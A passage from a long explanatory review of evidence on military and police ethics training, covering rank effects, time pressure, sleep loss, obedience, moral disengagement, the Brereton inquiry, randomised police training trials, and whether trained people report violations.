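Even a well-educated lieutenant usually reaches private soldiers through sergeants and corporals, as the Iraq course did. Researchers surveyed and interviewed soldiers in the Australian and Philippine armies to see how views on restraint varied with rank. An article in Good Authority calls the result a "paradox of rank", because the junior non-commissioned officers with the most influence over front-line soldiers are more resistant to norms of restraint. It suggests that intensive work with these sergeants and corporals could be particularly effective, but that commanders at the top remain essential.

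The surveys in the two countries worded the trilemma slightly differently. Filipino soldiers considered whether to "kill" a civilian, and Australians whether to "use lethal force against" one, so it is unwise to compare the two armies directly. The researchers also measured each soldier's views only once, so they could show that views differed by rank but not whether training had caused the difference. People who become majors may have thought differently from the start.

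Another Australian survey, which contributed to the ICRC study *The Roots of Restraint in War*, by Terry and McQuinn, examined the influence of peers. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, groups of soldiers read about a military operation, with different details added for each group. Soldiers who learned that most of the unit thought the operation unethical were, on average, ambivalent about it. Those who also learned that a legal officer objected were, on average, opposed, most noticeably among officers. A lawyer's advice seems to count for more when a soldier's comrades agree with it, which may help to explain why four years among like-minded cadets could achieve more than a few hours with a lecturer.

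Australia's experience is also a reason not to judge an army by its teaching. Good Authority notes that Australia's armed forces already made extensive efforts to emphasise ethics and the law of war, yet the country discovered that members of its special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. The surveys on rank covered the regular army but not special forces, so they can't show whether those units held different views.

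### When two lessons conflict

The United States also teaches human rights to other countries' forces. In 2018 it spent over $775 million on training nearly 63,000 military students from 155 countries. Since 2017, American law has required programmes that build up foreign militaries to include some teaching on the law of armed conflict, human rights and civilian control of the military. The courses treat respect for human rights and obedience to elected leaders as parts of the same professionalism, although the two can conflict if a government orders its troops to attack its own people.

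On 14 April 1979, President William Tolbert of Liberia ordered soldiers to fire on a crowd protesting against a proposed rise in the price of rice, and more than 40 people died in the chaos. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce, 2021) recounts that American instructors had been training the Liberian military for 18 years by then.

The United States rebuilt the Liberian armed forces after the country's civil war ended in 2003, with a heavy emphasis on human rights and civilian control. Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, surveyed the new force. Some soldiers heard a scenario much like Tolbert's order, with a political leader telling the military to put down protests by force. Among soldiers who had not heard it, those with more US training expressed the strongest support for human rights and democratic norms. Hearing the scenario made soldiers less willing to choose between human rights and obedience,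 and more concerned with cohesion, meaning loyalty to their unit and the military. The effect was strongest among those with more US training, who became less willing to put human rights first and lost more of their support for democratic norms.

Bell's most intensively educated cadets, by contrast, were the most protective of civilians when values clashed. But these West Point cadets were weighing something they had been taught against the safety of their friends, whereas the Liberians were weighing two things that the same instructors had taught them. West Point also gave its cadets years of practice in arguing about hard choices. Joyce writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that American policymakers largely ignore the possibility of a conflict like the Liberians' and, when they do consider it, expect soldiers to put human rights first.

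Joyce's experiment compares soldiers who heard the scenario with soldiers who did not, so it gives good evidence that the scenario changed their answers. The evidence about training is weaker because Liberian soldiers were not randomly assigned to American courses. The most heavily trained may have differed in rank, ambition or length of service, any of which could make a soldier more protective of the institution. Joyce calls the results preliminary and does not claim to predict when a unit would fire on a crowd. The results do show that soldiers' agreement with a norm on an ordinary questionnaire can weaken when the question includes an order to break it.

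## Why do people who know the rules still break them under pressure?

Before a soldier can follow a rule he knows, he has to notice what is happening, see that the rule applies, work out what it requires and want to comply more than he wants anything else at that moment. He may also have to act in front of friends who disagree. Private Tolland, who had passed his test on house searches, could have failed at any of these points when he smashed the cupboard. Perhaps he was watching the doorway for a gunman and barely thought of the furniture as somebody's property. Or perhaps he knew what he was doing and wanted to punish the family for what had happened to his friend's leg.

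Hurry and exhaustion mainly affect what people notice and how they judge it. Anger, orders and loyalty give a soldier reasons to break a rule he understands, and excuses let him do it without feeling guilty. Most of the experiments are about hurry and sleep loss, because researchers can impose those on volunteers.

### Hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), the best-known experiment, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. It was based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a temple official walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and an outsider stops to help him. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable or on careers for seminary graduates, then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a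 few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped in some way, compared with 45% of those sent straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late. The groups were small. Since 16 students helped in all, the percentages work out to 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10.

Darley and Batson also concluded that preparing a talk on the parable did not significantly increase helping, so people who doubt that ethics lessons work often cite the experiment. But 10 of the 19 students with the parable helped (53%), against 6 of the 21 with the careers talk (29%). That gap could be chance, but the results are also compatible with anything from a slight fall in helping to a rise of more than 50 percentage points. A study would need about 60 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting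 a gap as large as the one observed. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald disputed the "no effect" conclusion in the same journal in 1975. The parable seemed to matter most to students who were not in a hurry. They averaged 3.8 on a 0-to-5 scale of help with the parable and 1.7 without it, whereas the late students averaged 1.0 and 0.5. The experiment was too small to establish this pattern, but the pattern fits the idea that a reminder of one's values works only if there is time to apply it.

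In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students remembered the man as possibly needing help. Some had not realized this as they passed him. Their attention had narrowed to the errand, and they did not see the situation as calling for a moral decision. Others arrived anxious and upset, and seem to have decided not to stop because somebody was waiting for them.

Soldiers who fail to notice a moral problem under pressure need different training from those who notice it but press on. The first group needs practice at spotting such problems while busy with something else, so an instructor might place someone playing a wounded civilian on the route of an exercise without warning. Soldiers who press on because their commander expects them at a checkpoint need to hear from him which delays he will accept.

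Later experiments don't support a general rule that hurry makes people selfish. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* describes the findings on adults as contradictory, with time pressure making people more cooperative in some studies and more selfish in others. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 repetitions of an experiment in which people who had to decide quickly gave more money to a common fund than people who had to wait. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers counted everyone assigned to either condition. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, participants under high time pressure chose to help more often than those under none, the opposite of the result in the alley experiment. They also helped more when the situation concerned them more closely.

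The results probably conflict in part because the later experiments gave people a choice and asked for an answer, while helping in the seminary experiment meant noticing a man in a doorway and walking up to him. The seminary experiment is therefore still relevant to soldiers, and to AI operators who approve targets under time pressure, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

### Lack of sleep

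Exhausted people foresee fewer moral problems. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, put 62 first-year cadets at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy through two simulated combat missions. The cadets did one mission rested and the other after five days of sleeping about two and a half hours a day, and half of them did the rested mission first. Just before each mission, every cadet had ten minutes to list all the moral and tactical problems that might arise. A typical moral problem was how to limit civilian casualties when using artillery.

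Raters who did not know which cadets were tired counted the problems each cadet listed. Cadets listed an average of 2.96 moral problems when rested and 2.02 when tired, a fall of about a third. Tactical problems fell by about a quarter, from 4.70 to 3.51. The average importance of the problems they listed did not fall significantly. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made noticing the obvious problems almost automatic, which would mean that tired cadets mostly missed the less obvious ones. The comparison is strong because each cadet took part in both conditions, but the researchers recorded what the cadets wrote, not what they then did in the simulator.

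In an earlier experiment, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) gave cadets at two Norwegian academies five moral dilemmas, once when rested and once after similar sleep loss, and asked which arguments mattered most to them. Tired cadets relied less on principles and more on established rules. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether their reasoning also became more self-serving. The cadets who had reasoned most from principle when rested changed the most.

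*Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports that people working an ordinary night shift also moved from principles towards rules, but considerably less than the cadets did. By day, the workers averaged 51.2 for principled reasoning, about the same as the highest-scoring cadets (51.4) and well above the cadets' overall average of 35.4. The highest-scoring cadets had lost the most, so the workers' small drop suggests that the damage depends heavily on how much sleep a person has missed.

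It is hard to say whether tired people's answers to moral dilemmas are worse or just different. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, Killgore and colleagues (2007) kept 26 adults awake for more than two days. The participants took longer to decide on dilemmas that involved harming somebody directly, and those with high emotional intelligence (skill at reading and managing feelings) changed their judgments less. Killgore and colleagues concluded that sleep loss impairs the ability to combine emotion and reasoning. *Battlefield ethics training* summarises the result as slower decisions of the same quality, while Olsen and colleagues emphasise that the participants became more willing to accept difficult courses of action.

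Physical effort may have the opposite effect. In *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard* (Weippert, Rickler and colleagues, 2018), 32 men responded to dilemmas while riding exercise bicycles, and those cycling hardest tended to be less willing to sacrifice one person for the sake of others. All these participants were judging imaginary cases, so their answers harmed nobody. The results show that strain changes moral reasoning, but not that it makes people behave badly.

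Studies of cheating come closer to measuring what people do. According to *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of the research, participants in one study cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night. The review found few studies of ethical decisions, however. Some soldiers sleep even less than those participants did. Olsen and colleagues cite officers who slept four hours a day for months on deployment. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* describes an anonymous survey of 679 American soldiers in Afghanistan that linked insufficient sleep to accidents and mistakes. The survey fits the setting better but concerns errors more than wrongdoing.

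Exhaustion impairs some skills more than others. In a Norwegian study published in 2005, sleep-deprived naval cadets took 46% longer than rested ones to plan a rescue, and experts rated their plans lower, but the tired cadets made fewer procedural errors. Together with the shift towards rules, this suggests that a course should turn the most important prohibitions into short rules that soldiers rehearse until following them takes little thought. Units should also discuss the less obvious dangers of an operation while they are still rested. If commanders can arrange for soldiers to rest, they should not rely on teaching to make up for five days without sleep.

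### Orders and comrades

In an experiment published in 2001, Norwegian researchers observed 44 cadets under several pressures at once during a week-long combat course. On the fifth night, after the cadets had had almost no sleep, their instructors ordered them to attack a dimly lit camp with live ammunition. The cadets expected realistic dummies, but the figures in the camp were people, who kept still while the team leaders studied the camp and began moving once the teams were in position. The cadets were then ordered to fire, not knowing that the instructors had disabled their weapons.

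Twenty-six cadets (59%) pulled the trigger. Fifteen of them said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual, and the other 11 had noticed something, such as movement, and fired anyway. The 18 who held their fire said they had seen people in the target area, but only one of them tried to warn the others.

Fifteen cadets did not see the problem, 11 saw signs of it and obeyed, and nearly all of those who refused kept quiet. Better target recognition might have helped the 15, while the 11 needed practice at questioning an order that no longer matched the scene. The silent cadets had already made the right decision for themselves, so a lesson on the law would have told them little. They needed practice at shouting "cease fire" in front of their team.

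The experiment does not show how much of this was due to sleep loss, because no rested group went through the same attack. The cadets also had good reason to trust their instructors, who would not normally put living people on a firing range, so a cadet who saw a figure move might reasonably have assumed that the dummies had motors. The same problem affects Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. People may obey partly because they trust the person in charge to prevent serious harm.

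In war, that trust can be fatal. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 30 people. The crew thought they were firing on another building, which they had heard insurgents had seized. US military investigators concluded that the crew had broken the law of war by failing to exercise judgment when what they saw did not match the ground commander's description of that building. Equipment had also malfunctioned, and headquarters had given an inexperienced crew a mission beyond its competence. More lessons on the law would probably not have prevented the attack, but practice at stopping to resolve such a mismatch might have.

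Unlike obedience, loyalty to a small group can influence soldiers without anyone giving an order. Canadian researchers collected 2,512 survey responses from task forces that served in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010. Soldiers agreed more with statements of the law, such as that all detainees deserve dignity and respect, than with statements that set the law against loyalty, such as that they would report breaches even if comrades retaliated. Junior soldiers agreed least with both kinds. The survey measured opinions, but it shows that a soldier can accept a rule and still be reluctant to follow it if that means losing his friends' goodwill.

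Armies encourage this loyalty because soldiers who trust one another fight better. The US Army's Warrior Ethos, a short creed, includes promises always to put the mission first and never to leave a fallen comrade. Army doctrine does not explain what to do if the two promises conflict, and the creed does not mention a comrade who is about to commit a crime. One proposal would add a promise to help comrades remain ethical warriors. Loyalty would then support the rule, because stopping a friend from committing a crime would count as protecting him. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding such a promise changes what soldiers do.

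### Anger and excuses

In November 2005, after a roadside bomb killed a member of their unit, US Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha. The killings prompted General Casey to request the ethics survey. Researchers can't ethically recreate such a loss in an experiment, so the evidence on anger comes from the surveys that linked misconduct to aggression and combat exposure. These surveys can't show whether anger came before the misconduct, or whether soldiers who were already aggressive both fought more and behaved worse. They do support teaching sergeants, as the Iraq course did, to treat the hours after a casualty as dangerous.

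Anger fades, but a soldier may go on mistreating people if he finds ways to excuse it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. He argued that people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that certain ways of thinking stop them from doing so. He applied this theory to atrocities in 1999.

Tolland could use all of these excuses for the cupboard. He might tell himself that rough searches save lives, that he was only "clearing" the room, and that other platoons do far worse. He could put the responsibility on his sergeant, or spread it over the whole squad. He could play down the damage, decide that the family must have known about the bomb, or stop thinking of them as people like himself. He could do all this without forgetting the rule. If the excuses work, he will be less reluctant at the next house.

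The official inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016, led by the judge Paul Brereton, describes something similar but much graver. It found credible information about 23 incidents in which soldiers unlawfully killed non-combatants, prisoners or people too badly hurt to fight, and two more in which they mistreated such people. Ignorance of the law was not the cause, as the inquiry heard nothing to suggest that anybody had claimed the killings were lawful. Some soldiers carried "throwdowns", such as pistols and radios, to place beside bodies before taking photographs. The practice probably began as a way to avoid awkward questions when someone they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed, but soldiers later used it to conceal murder. They also thought certain rules on using force and handling detainees were wrong, and looked for ways around them.

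Bandura's account fits this history, but an inquiry that reconstructs events years later can't prove that the excuses came first. Some soldiers may have killed for other reasons and justified it afterwards. Either way, the planted radios suggest that a course should cover the first small lie as well as the murder, and use excuses the unit's soldiers would recognise as their own. Those lessons would achieve little if leaders tolerated such lies.

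### Should training appeal to law or to values?

States accepted the duty to teach the law of war on the assumption that knowledge of it would help prevent violations. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015) reports that scholars now regard such knowledge as insufficient. The ICRC's *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), by Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard, also found that knowing the law does not ensure compliance. They advised armed forces to issue clear orders, backed by discipline, and advised the ICRC to present international humanitarian law as a legal and political matter, because "the idea that the bearer of weapons is morally autonomous is inappropriate".

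There is a good case for relying on rules rather than on soldiers' own values. Soldiers act in groups and under orders, and one who follows his own values may favour his friends. A soldier who believes he is saving lives can also use moral reasoning to excuse a great deal. Rules leave less room for favouritism and excuses, and the Norwegian cadets' answers suggest that people still rely on rules when they are too tired to weigh principles.

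The legal scholar Dale Stephens argued in 2014 that many questions in international humanitarian law (IHL) have no fixed answer. For example, a commander has to judge how much harm to civilians is excessive, and his values will affect that judgment whether or not anyone has taught him to examine them. Stephens also warned that legal language can dull a person's sense of what he is doing. On this view, an army that teaches only law leaves its soldiers unprepared for decisions that the law does not settle.

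The ICRC changed its position in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018). It still considered legal rules necessary, but gave more weight to informal norms, the influence of junior sergeants and corporals, and whether restraint had become part of a soldier's identity. In the study's summary, soldiers should move from thinking "it is against the law" to thinking "it is not who we are".

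The Australian case supports both sides. The special forces knew the law and evaded the rules they did not respect, which suggests that rules need soldiers' assent. But they also had a strong shared identity, which helped protect the killers. An appeal to "who we are" restrains soldiers only if the people they admire practise restraint, and a new private sees how his corporal behaves long before he reads the unit's stated values.

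Neither ICRC study assigned some units to training based on law and others to training based on identity, so the dispute remains open. The evidence on pressure suggests that soldiers need both, at different moments. They have to follow a few fixed prohibitions, such as the ban on harming prisoners, even when they are exhausted or have just lost a friend. Discussing values is most useful beforehand, when a squad has time to decide what it will do if one of its members starts hitting somebody.

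## Which teaching methods carry over to decisions made under stress?

A squad may agree in advance what to do if one of its members starts hitting a civilian, but it may have to act on that agreement weeks later, perhaps after a night without sleep. Psychologists call the use of a lesson in a new setting "transfer". Armies have rarely measured it, because they teach and test most ethics in classrooms.

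### Lectures and slides

A lecture affects a soldier's conduct only if he later recalls the rule and works out how it applies to his situation. Stress makes that less likely because, as Messervey and colleagues argue in *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking*, people under stress rely more on automatic responses than on the careful reasoning practiced in classrooms. Short, well-rehearsed prohibitions are more likely to affect conduct, but many ethical problems have no ready-made rule. About a quarter of American troops surveyed in Iraq had faced an ethical situation in which they were unsure how to respond, though most had received ethics training.

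Outside the military, researchers have evaluated enough ethics courses to combine the results in meta-analyses. The early results were discouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009) covered 25 programmes and found a minimal effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) covered 26 evaluations and found a modest effect, which varied with the course's content and delivery and with the outcome measured.

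A later meta-analysis of 66 studies, covering 106 science-ethics courses and 10,069 participants, compared ways of delivering the courses. Teaching people how to work through an ethical problem worked best face to face. Online teaching worked best when it kept to rules and compliance, and courses that mixed the two formats did best overall. For an army, this suggests that slides can teach the Soldier's Rules but are a poor way to teach judgment.

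Evaluators of ethics courses usually measure what participants know, how they see ethical issues, or how they reason about written cases. The pooled effects therefore can't show that graduates behave better in a laboratory, let alone in a war. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) found that focused, professional workshops worked especially well in business ethics, but that many of the measures used had considerable problems. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and Leão also judged the effect of teaching to be positive but the measures weak and inconsistent. They called for control groups, follow-up and more research on behaviour.

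The participants are also very different from soldiers. *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026) notes that earlier reviews concentrated on academic settings. A student who takes an ethics module may never face the problem it describes, and does not have to think about it under fire.

### Case discussion

Discussing a case gives people practice in spotting a moral problem and thinking of more than one way to deal with it. They also find out what their comrades think, which matters if soldiers keep quiet because they fear standing alone.

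In a study published in 2011, the Swiss Armed Forces tested this approach in a one-week course. Participants learned a method for working through moral dilemmas and practised it together. They had to analyse the situation, propose and evaluate alternative solutions, and justify their choice. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign people to the training at random.

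Participants became better at all of these steps. They also noticed more of the moral and practical issues at stake, processed moral information better and thought of more ways to compensate for the harm their decision would cause. The gains in noticing issues and working through the steps were still present at a later follow-up. The long-term findings do not include the other two gains.

The course's measured results are better evidence than a satisfaction survey, and the lasting gain in awareness is encouraging because people under pressure often fail to notice an ethical problem. But participants were responding to situations already presented to them as dilemmas. A soldier searching a house gets no such cue and has only seconds to work through the steps the course teaches.

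Studies of student nurses and dietitians provide some evidence that talking to peers helps. *A narrative review of undergraduate peer-based healthcare ethics teaching* describes a study of 171 dietetics students, whose moral-judgment scores rose more in programmes that encouraged them to discuss dilemmas with one another. The length of the programme made no difference. Among 52 nursing students, those who reported more discussion with peers also gained more, though students who enjoy arguing about ethics may improve faster anyway. Discussion doesn't always help. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* includes a seven-week nursing course of lectures, group discussions and films about ethics that did not change students' moral-sensitivity scores.

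In the Dutch armed forces, researchers developed a tool that helps groups reflect on the values involved in a decision. *Advancing ethics support in military organizations* reports on 45 meetings with trainers and evaluation notes from 755 participants. It suggests that the tool works by prompting reflection and empathy, and by creating psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished. The role of psychological safety is plausible in an army, where a private may have to disagree with a sergeant. But the notes record only what participants thought of the sessions, so they don't show whether participants spoke up more readily afterwards.

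### Leaders and instructors

Leader-led talks, like those in the Iraq course, draw on the authority of someone who will also judge what the soldier does the next day. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) describes the closest police equivalent, a 2018 study in which supervisors asked officers to reflect on how they had made decisions during recent incidents, while treating the officers with the fairness they were supposed to show the public. In official records, the officers were significantly less likely to make arrests six weeks after the conversations. Fewer arrests aren't always better policing, but the result shows that a conversation with a superior about real decisions can change what people do at work.

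Armies also train instructors, who then teach many others. This spreads a course cheaply and can let soldiers learn from people they respect. In *Battlefield ethics training*, Canadian defence researcher Megan Thompson and military doctor Rakesh Jetly recall that soldiers saw traditional stress-management lessons as barely relevant because the mental health professionals who taught them had little operational experience.

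The Dutch Trainer Course in Military Ethics shows how much can remain unknown about this method. Pluis and colleagues published their study of it in October 2026, when the Dutch military wanted to move from teaching rules towards developing character. Based on participants' accounts, they recommend more practical lessons, such as case studies, because ethics is partly a skill. They also recommend more attention to new technology and to the tension between rules and character.

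The larger sample and the before-and-after measurements they call for would show whether the instructors had changed, but not whether the soldiers had. An instructor may come back from the course with better judgment and then have only a short session to pass it on.

### Ethical problems inside a field exercise

Thompson and Jetly propose adding moral problems to the exhausting exercises that units complete before they deploy, so that soldiers practise while tired, short of time and occupied with a military task. The idea is that people find a response more easily under stress if they have rehearsed it under similar stress, and that rehearsal weakens competing responses, such as carrying on with the mission. Rehearsal should also give soldiers confidence, because a soldier who has already stopped a patrol in an exercise to deal with a beating knows that he can do it and what happens next.

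Canada staged ethical problems in Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week live exercise that was the last major test for its battle groups before Afghanistan. While soldiers patrolled or mentored Afghan police, they might come across a woman being beaten, or hear about theft, hazing or sexual abuse by Afghan forces. The exercise controllers watched whether anyone responded and whether the report passed up through every level of command. If it didn't, they could stage the incident again, insert a new one, or stop and talk to the unit's leaders. They then explained the problem to the soldiers involved and returned to it in the formal debriefing.

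The exercise tests things that a classroom leaves out. Soldiers aren't told that the next event is an ethical one, and a soldier who notices has to persuade a busy commander to care. The controllers can also see where the response broke down. If a corporal promptly reported the beating and headquarters ignored him, the corporal doesn't need another lesson.

However, Thompson and Jetly argue for this method but do not report a trial of it. No one compared soldiers who met these incidents with soldiers who did the exercise without them, or followed either group to Afghanistan. They cite the evaluation in Iraq as support, but mistakenly describe it as comparing the same soldiers before and after training, when it surveyed two different samples. The course it evaluated was also a film-based discussion, so it provides little evidence about exercises.

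Soldiers also know that controllers plant incidents during exercises, so they may learn to look out for the woman by the road because she is probably a test. Varying the incidents would help. So would leaving some without a good solution, as recommended in an officer-education proposal that Thompson and Jetly discuss. They warn that the method also has drawbacks. Making soldiers more aware of moral problems may leave some more vulnerable, at least at first, and soldiers who raise concerns may face bullying from colleagues. Trainers with full schedules would also have to write the scenarios and collect suitable cases from returning units.

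Messervey and colleagues would add three techniques to realistic training: affect-labelling (putting one's emotion into words), goal-setting and perspective-taking (considering how the situation looks to somebody else). Each targets the moment when anger or fear takes over, and the researchers describe how to test whether they improve behaviour. A field exercise would suit such a test, because observers could compare how randomly chosen companies, some using the techniques and some not, handle the same unfamiliar incident while exhausted.

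### Police trials with recorded conduct

No army appears to have randomly assigned ethics training and then checked independent records of what its soldiers did. Police departments have come closer. In Chicago, Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 officers to a new course in situational decision-making. The other officers took the department's usual courses, so the trial compares the new course with other training.

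The researchers first trained 31 police instructors and revised the course on their advice. Officers then attended four sessions of four hours each, usually several weeks apart, in groups of about 16. The course taught them to recognise when stress or anger was affecting them, to think of more than one explanation for what they saw, and to consider more than one response. It didn't tell them what to do in each situation. They learned to look for "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst or taking someone's behaviour as a personal insult. One exercise asked them to describe only what a camera would have recorded, such as a man refusing to show his identity card, and to leave out interpretations, such as that he was being disrespectful.

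Officers practised in about 12 simulator scenarios, in which a trainer controlled the responses of life-size figures projected on a screen. Roughly 60% of the scenarios were threatening, so that officers would not just learn to relax. After each scenario, trainers asked what the officer had thought was happening, on what evidence, and what else it could have been. Chicago had trained all its recruits on simulators since 2014, and Dube and colleagues see these active debriefings as the difference between that training and this one.

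The table shows police records from the first four months after training and what happened to the effect later. "Discretionary arrests" are arrests for offences such as disobeying an officer, and they often result from an officer's irritation.

| Outcome | Other courses | New course | p-value | Later in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers a month | 38.1 | 29.2 | 0.051 | No significant effect |
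| Discretionary arrests per 1,000 officers a month | 36.8 | 28.4 | 0.048 | 26% lower in months 5–8, no significant effect in months 9–12 |
| Days off for injury per officer a month | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.001 | Effect faded from month 5 |

In the trial by Dube and colleagues, officers' use of non-lethal force fell by 23% in the first four months, though the data are compatible with anything from no change to a cut of nearly half. Over the whole year the reduction was 12%. If officers' general rate of using force stayed about the same, that implies a reduction of only 6% or 7% across the last eight months. The researchers can't say when the effect faded, because the later estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from the first, but they expect that officers would need refresher courses. There were only 20 police shootings in a year among all the officers in the trial, too few to test for an effect.

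Officers file the reports on force themselves, so a course that made them more reluctant to report scuffles would produce the same figures as one that prevented scuffles. Hiding an incident would take some effort, though, because department rules require a report whenever a person resists, and the data link each incident to every officer involved. Complaints against officers did not change significantly, although that measure was incomplete. Injuries fell, which suggests that officers weren't putting themselves in danger by holding back. They were also about as active as before in traffic stops, gun seizures and other work.

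Tests about four months after the course suggest how it might have worked. Trained officers were better than the comparison group at recalling details that contradicted their own interpretation of a photograph, and they made decisions faster. In the simulator, they fired more often at people who posed a direct threat, but no more often at people who did not. According to J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from a research network that promotes randomised trials, Ohio's police training commission has unanimously approved a recommendation to adopt the course across the state.

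The other trial tested training in procedural justice, which means letting people have their say and treating them neutrally and with respect. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) matched 28 police officers in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for 40 hours of training. The course included role-play, discussion of scenarios and plans for supervision, and a one-hour refresher followed about three months later. For nine months, the officers patrolled high-crime streets that the researchers had also assigned at random.

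Observers rode with officers on 129 shifts without knowing which of them had taken the course. They scored trained officers about a seventh as high as the others for disrespect towards the public. Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than on the comparison streets during the trial.

The trial measured force by asking residents whether the police on their street used more than they had to, not by counting uses of force. Residents reported less unnecessary force on the trained officers' streets. But Weisburd and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Untrained officers also did roughly half of the policing on the trained officers' streets, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

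Only 14 officers were trained, so a few unusual people could have affected the results. All 14 also knew an observer was in the car. The lower number of arrests is harder to dismiss because it covers the whole period. The researchers did not follow the officers' behaviour after the nine months, so the trial can't show how long the improvement would have lasted without the project and its supervision.

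### How far police results apply to war

Chicago's course deals with the problem of settling on the first explanation, which soldiers also face. An officer might do this on seeing something glint in a man's hand, and a soldier on seeing a man on a roof with a telephone. The course's benefit did not differ significantly between districts with high and low crime, which is a small reason to think it might hold in more dangerous places.

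The trials did not measure how well the training works under grief, a desire for revenge or days without sleep. Police officers go home after a shift, and in Chicago they had weeks between sessions to try out what they had learned. Private Tolland searched the house the day after his friend lost a leg, with the squad he would eat and sleep beside that night. A habit of asking "What else could I be missing?" might have kept him from assuming the family knew about the bomb. It would have done less for a soldier who knew the family was innocent and wanted to hurt someone anyway.

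The law also differs. A police officer may use force only in response to what a person does, whereas a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Training that reduces total force is therefore a success for a police department, but an army would need to know whether force against civilians had fallen. The Chicago simulator results are more relevant here than the field results because they separate justified shots from unjustified ones. Record-keeping differs too, since police officers must file a report after a struggle and work in a city with courts and complaint systems.

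### What the more successful programmes shared

Four programmes have some evidence of changed conduct: the course in Iraq, the two police trials and the supervisors' conversations. In all four, participants discussed concrete situations close to their own work and then went straight back to that work. In three, the organisation's own leaders or instructors taught or led the discussion. Participants in both police trials also practised acting out decisions and received feedback, but those in Iraq did not, so this practice may help without being essential. Teaching time ranged from 90 minutes to 40 hours, so it is hard to attribute the changes to longer teaching.

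This pattern is weak evidence about causes. The four programmes stand out because they had good results, and other courses with realistic scenarios have not always had them. Dube and colleagues report mixed results from the few rigorous evaluations of de-escalation training, which teaches police officers to calm a confrontation. Nobody has tested one course without the leader, the debriefing or the simulator to see which part mattered. The evidence on conduct also varies in quality, from self-report in Iraq to blinded observers in the three-city trial.

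Realistic discussion and practice still have better support than lectures alone, which no comparable evidence links to conduct. Timing deserves as much attention as method. The Chicago effect was clearest for about four months, and the Iraq evaluation did not cover a longer period. A battalion that trains once, two months before a nine-month tour, could lose much of the benefit before the tour is half over.

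## Do trained people report violations by their own side?

The Chicago and three-city courses taught police officers to manage their own conduct. Soldiers' ethics training also asks them to respond to other people's misconduct, usually with a single instruction to report violations. But a soldier may have to stop a comrade during a violation, report it afterwards, or tell investigators the truth.

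A soldier may have only seconds to stop a comrade. A private may have to shout at a sergeant in the middle of a search, when he could be wrong about what he has seen. If he succeeds, nobody is badly hurt and there may be little left to report. Reporting allows time to think, but it makes a friend a suspect, and the soldier who reports must keep living and patrolling with that friend's friends. (An AI operator who reports a faulty recommendation accuses nobody, unless a colleague has already approved it.) An inquiry may come years later, when a witness has a career and a family to protect and may have to admit what he did himself.

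Private Tolland would have that last problem, because anyone investigating the blow to the homeowner would also ask about the cupboard.

### What people predict and what they do

In an experiment in Amsterdam, published in 2012, a stern, formally dressed researcher asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then told an invented cover story, in which he wanted to repeat on students a sensory deprivation study from Rome where participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and two had asked to stop but had not been allowed to. Each student was to write a message urging the friends they had named to sign up, using at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the dangers.

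The researcher left the student alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. Students who thought the study was unethical could report it anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox. The research team also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they and an average student at their university would do.

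| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for an average student | What 149 participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused, without reporting | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Chance can't explain a gap this large, since the true reporting rate among such students is plausibly between 6% and 15%. However, the students who made predictions were not the ones who faced the request, and an ethical problem is probably easier to spot in a written description than in the middle of an appointment.

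Refusing and reporting were largely separate. In all, 26 students refused to write the message, but only five of them also posted a form. The other nine reports came from students who wrote the message and then objected to the study anonymously. The researchers suspected that some of those who refused did not realise they could do anything more. After refusing, they tended to lose interest in their surroundings, including the forms. A soldier who has learned to refuse an unlawful order may likewise feel that he has done his duty by not taking part.

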